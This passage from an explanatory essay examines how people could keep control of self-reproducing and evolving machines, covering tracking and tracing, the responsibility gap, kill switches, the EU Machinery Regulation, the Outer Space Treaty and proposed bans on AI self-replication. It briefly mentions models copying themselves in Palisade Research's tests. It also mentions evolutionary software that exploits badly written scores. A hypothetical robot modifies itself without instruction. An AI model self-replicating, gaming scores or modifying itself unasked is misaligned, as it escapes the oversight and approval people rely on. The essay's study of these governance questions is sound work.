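**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A digging robot might make a similar mistake if it learned to avoid orange jackets instead of people. It would pass tests in which everyone wore a jacket, but fail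 to avoid someone who had taken theirs off.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the machine acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, somebody who understands a machine and approves it in advance can have more control than an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

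Meeting both conditions does not make a machine good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. The account also does not specify whose reasons the machine should follow. On a shared site, the owner, the workers nearby and the government might all disagree.

Eiben and colleagues applied the two conditions to evolving robots. They think that a reproduction centre and simulations of future generations would largely meet the tracking condition, because people could see what was being produced and stop it if it went against human interests. They consider tracing unsolved because nobody yet understands this kind of evolutionary process well enough. They also require that people monitor the robots as they develop.

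Tracing is much easier for machines that copy themselves exactly, because a person who understands one understands them all. It is also possible for a system like JARVIS, which produces a written plan, provided the person who approves the plan understands it. In a large, varied population, nobody could understand each robot, and people could at most understand the process that made them.

### The responsibility gap

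A responsibility gap exists when somebody ought to answer for a serious risk but nobody is an obvious candidate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise with a weapon. The programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but have had too little training to know the limits. No single person meets both halves of the tracing condition.

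The same could happen with evolving robots. The people who write the evolutionary software may know that it exploits badly written scores, but leave safety to the company that runs the site. The company may accept responsibility while believing the software produces only safe designs. Eiben and colleagues also question how far the designers of the genetic code and mutation process can be responsible for effects several generations later.

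Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin for the result, because they chose a method they knew to be random. The example suggests that an owner who releases an evolving population of machines, knowing that nobody can predict its descendants, is responsible for taking that risk. This is fair only if the owner knew this. Holding people responsible for machines they could neither understand nor control may be unjust, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts may find such responsibility difficult to enforce.

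Responsibility also concerns what people do before an accident, including who takes precautions and who watches for trouble. An organisation could therefore name one person to approve or refuse each release, train that person to understand the machines and give them enough time to review each design. The review would do little good if they had only 30 seconds per design.

### Reluctance to switch robots off

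People who are able to stop a population of robots may not want to. They might feel affection for the robots, and Eiben and colleagues suggest they might also believe the robots are alive. Reproduction is often considered a crucial difference between living and non-living things, and these robots would have both reproduced and evolved. People might feel obligations towards them, as many do towards whales or dogs, and ask whether using a kill switch would turn off a machine or kill a living being.

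These are good reasons to expect such feelings, but weaker reasons to think the robots would deserve protection. Mules usually cannot reproduce, but it is still wrong to mistreat them. Ofria's computer programs reproduced and evolved, yet few people would say he wronged the ones he deleted. A robot that could suffer would have a much stronger claim to protection, whether or not it could reproduce.

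The choice may also be less stark because the kill switch in Eiben's EvoSphere concept stops only reproduction, so people could use it early without ending any robot's operation. Owners could also decide in advance what would make them shut a population down, before anyone became attached to it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into use in the EU. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation changed in July 2026, but a later document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website gives the same starting date.

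Under the regulation, a manufacturer must identify and reduce a machine's hazards before selling it or putting it into use. For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", these include hazards that may arise later because the machine is meant to change, as long as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The regulation does not define the term but mostly uses it for software that learns. It has no rules specifically about machines that reproduce or inherit changes.

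Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. An independent body must be involved if a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person comes near, and even then the stricter procedure covers only that system. Software that evolved a robot's legs would not trigger the procedure just by doing so. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

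- **Type examination:** the independent body examines one type, and the manufacturer makes sure that production matches it. This suits identical copies.
- **Unit verification:** the body checks an individual machine. This suits a unique robot but would be impractical for a million of them.
- **Full quality assurance:** the body assesses the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. This may be the most practical choice for a workshop that makes many different robots, although approving a process does not guarantee that every product is safe.

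The regulation also requires manufacturers to account appropriately for design changes during series production and, where the risks justify it, to test samples of machines already on the market. Authorities can ask for a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something people can understand, which fits a written program better than an evolved neural network.

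Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell its operators what it is about to do and why. Manufacturers must also ensure that the machine stores data whenever its safety software makes a decision, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, the agricultural machinery trade association. These records could help investigators trace a fault after an accident.

The law treats a change to a machine already on the market or in use as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes significant new protection necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the altered machine assessed again, unless they are a private individual changing a machine for their own use. An introductory note in the European Union's *Regulation of the European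 Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the adopted text of the same law, adds that repairs do not count as substantial modifications if the machine still meets the requirements.

Suppose a warehouse robot fits itself with a stronger gripper that could crush a hand. If the manufacturer planned for such changes, the original assessment should have covered the danger. If the warehouse's owner told the robot to make the change, the owner probably has to have the robot reassessed. But if the robot made the change without instruction, the law's wording does not settle who counts as having made it, because the duties fall on people and companies. A court might hold the owner responsible.

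A new robot would need its own assessment because it is not a modification of its parent. The company running a central workshop would clearly be the manufacturer of the robots built there, but it is less clear who the manufacturer would be if one robot built another in a forest and switched it on. The regulation also exempts machines built specially for research and temporary use in a laboratory, and this exemption would probably cover a project like the mother robot.

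The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended several laws, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, as a result, machinery no longer falls under the technical rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In principle, manufacturers will not need a second assessment under that act, which avoids duplicated work but makes the gaps in the Machinery Regulation more important.

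### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not mention self-reproducing machines, but two of its articles would apply to a lunar factory that copied itself. One of them, Article VI, makes each member country internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate government must also authorise and continually supervise what a company does there. This closes part of the responsibility gap, because a government cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that no engineer understood the machine.

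The article does not specify how close the supervision must be, or whether permission for the first factory covers its copies. A government could use the licence to cap the number of machines and require new approval for any design change. It could barely supervise probes at another star, since a command would take more than four years to reach even the nearest one.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmfully contaminating space, and to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing back material from elsewhere. They must also take account of one another's interests. If a country has reason to believe that a planned activity could harmfully interfere with other countries' peaceful activities, it must consult them before going ahead. This could plausibly apply to a growing industry that might take over the best sites near the Moon's south pole. However, the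 treaty does not define harmful contamination, and because it requires only consultation, other countries could object to a self-reproducing factory but could not use this article to veto it.

### Proposals to ban AI self-replication

Some scientists want a more direct prohibition. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their proposal covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviour, and its organisers gave autonomous self-replication as one example.

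Neither document is binding. Both are mainly about AI software, so it is unclear how they would apply to physical machines. The Beijing proposal would probably cover a factory run by an AI agent that designed improved versions of itself. It might not cover Ellery's lunar machine, which could multiply using fixed circuits and little AI.

A ban on the ability to self-replicate would also be harder to apply than a ban on self-replication itself. Regulators would have to decide whether the ban covered the models that copied themselves in Palisade Research's tests or only their unauthorised use. The Beijing wording does not specify whether one approval covers a single copy or all the copies that follow. If each copy needed its own approval, a population that tripled for 13 generations would require nearly 1.6 million decisions instead of one.
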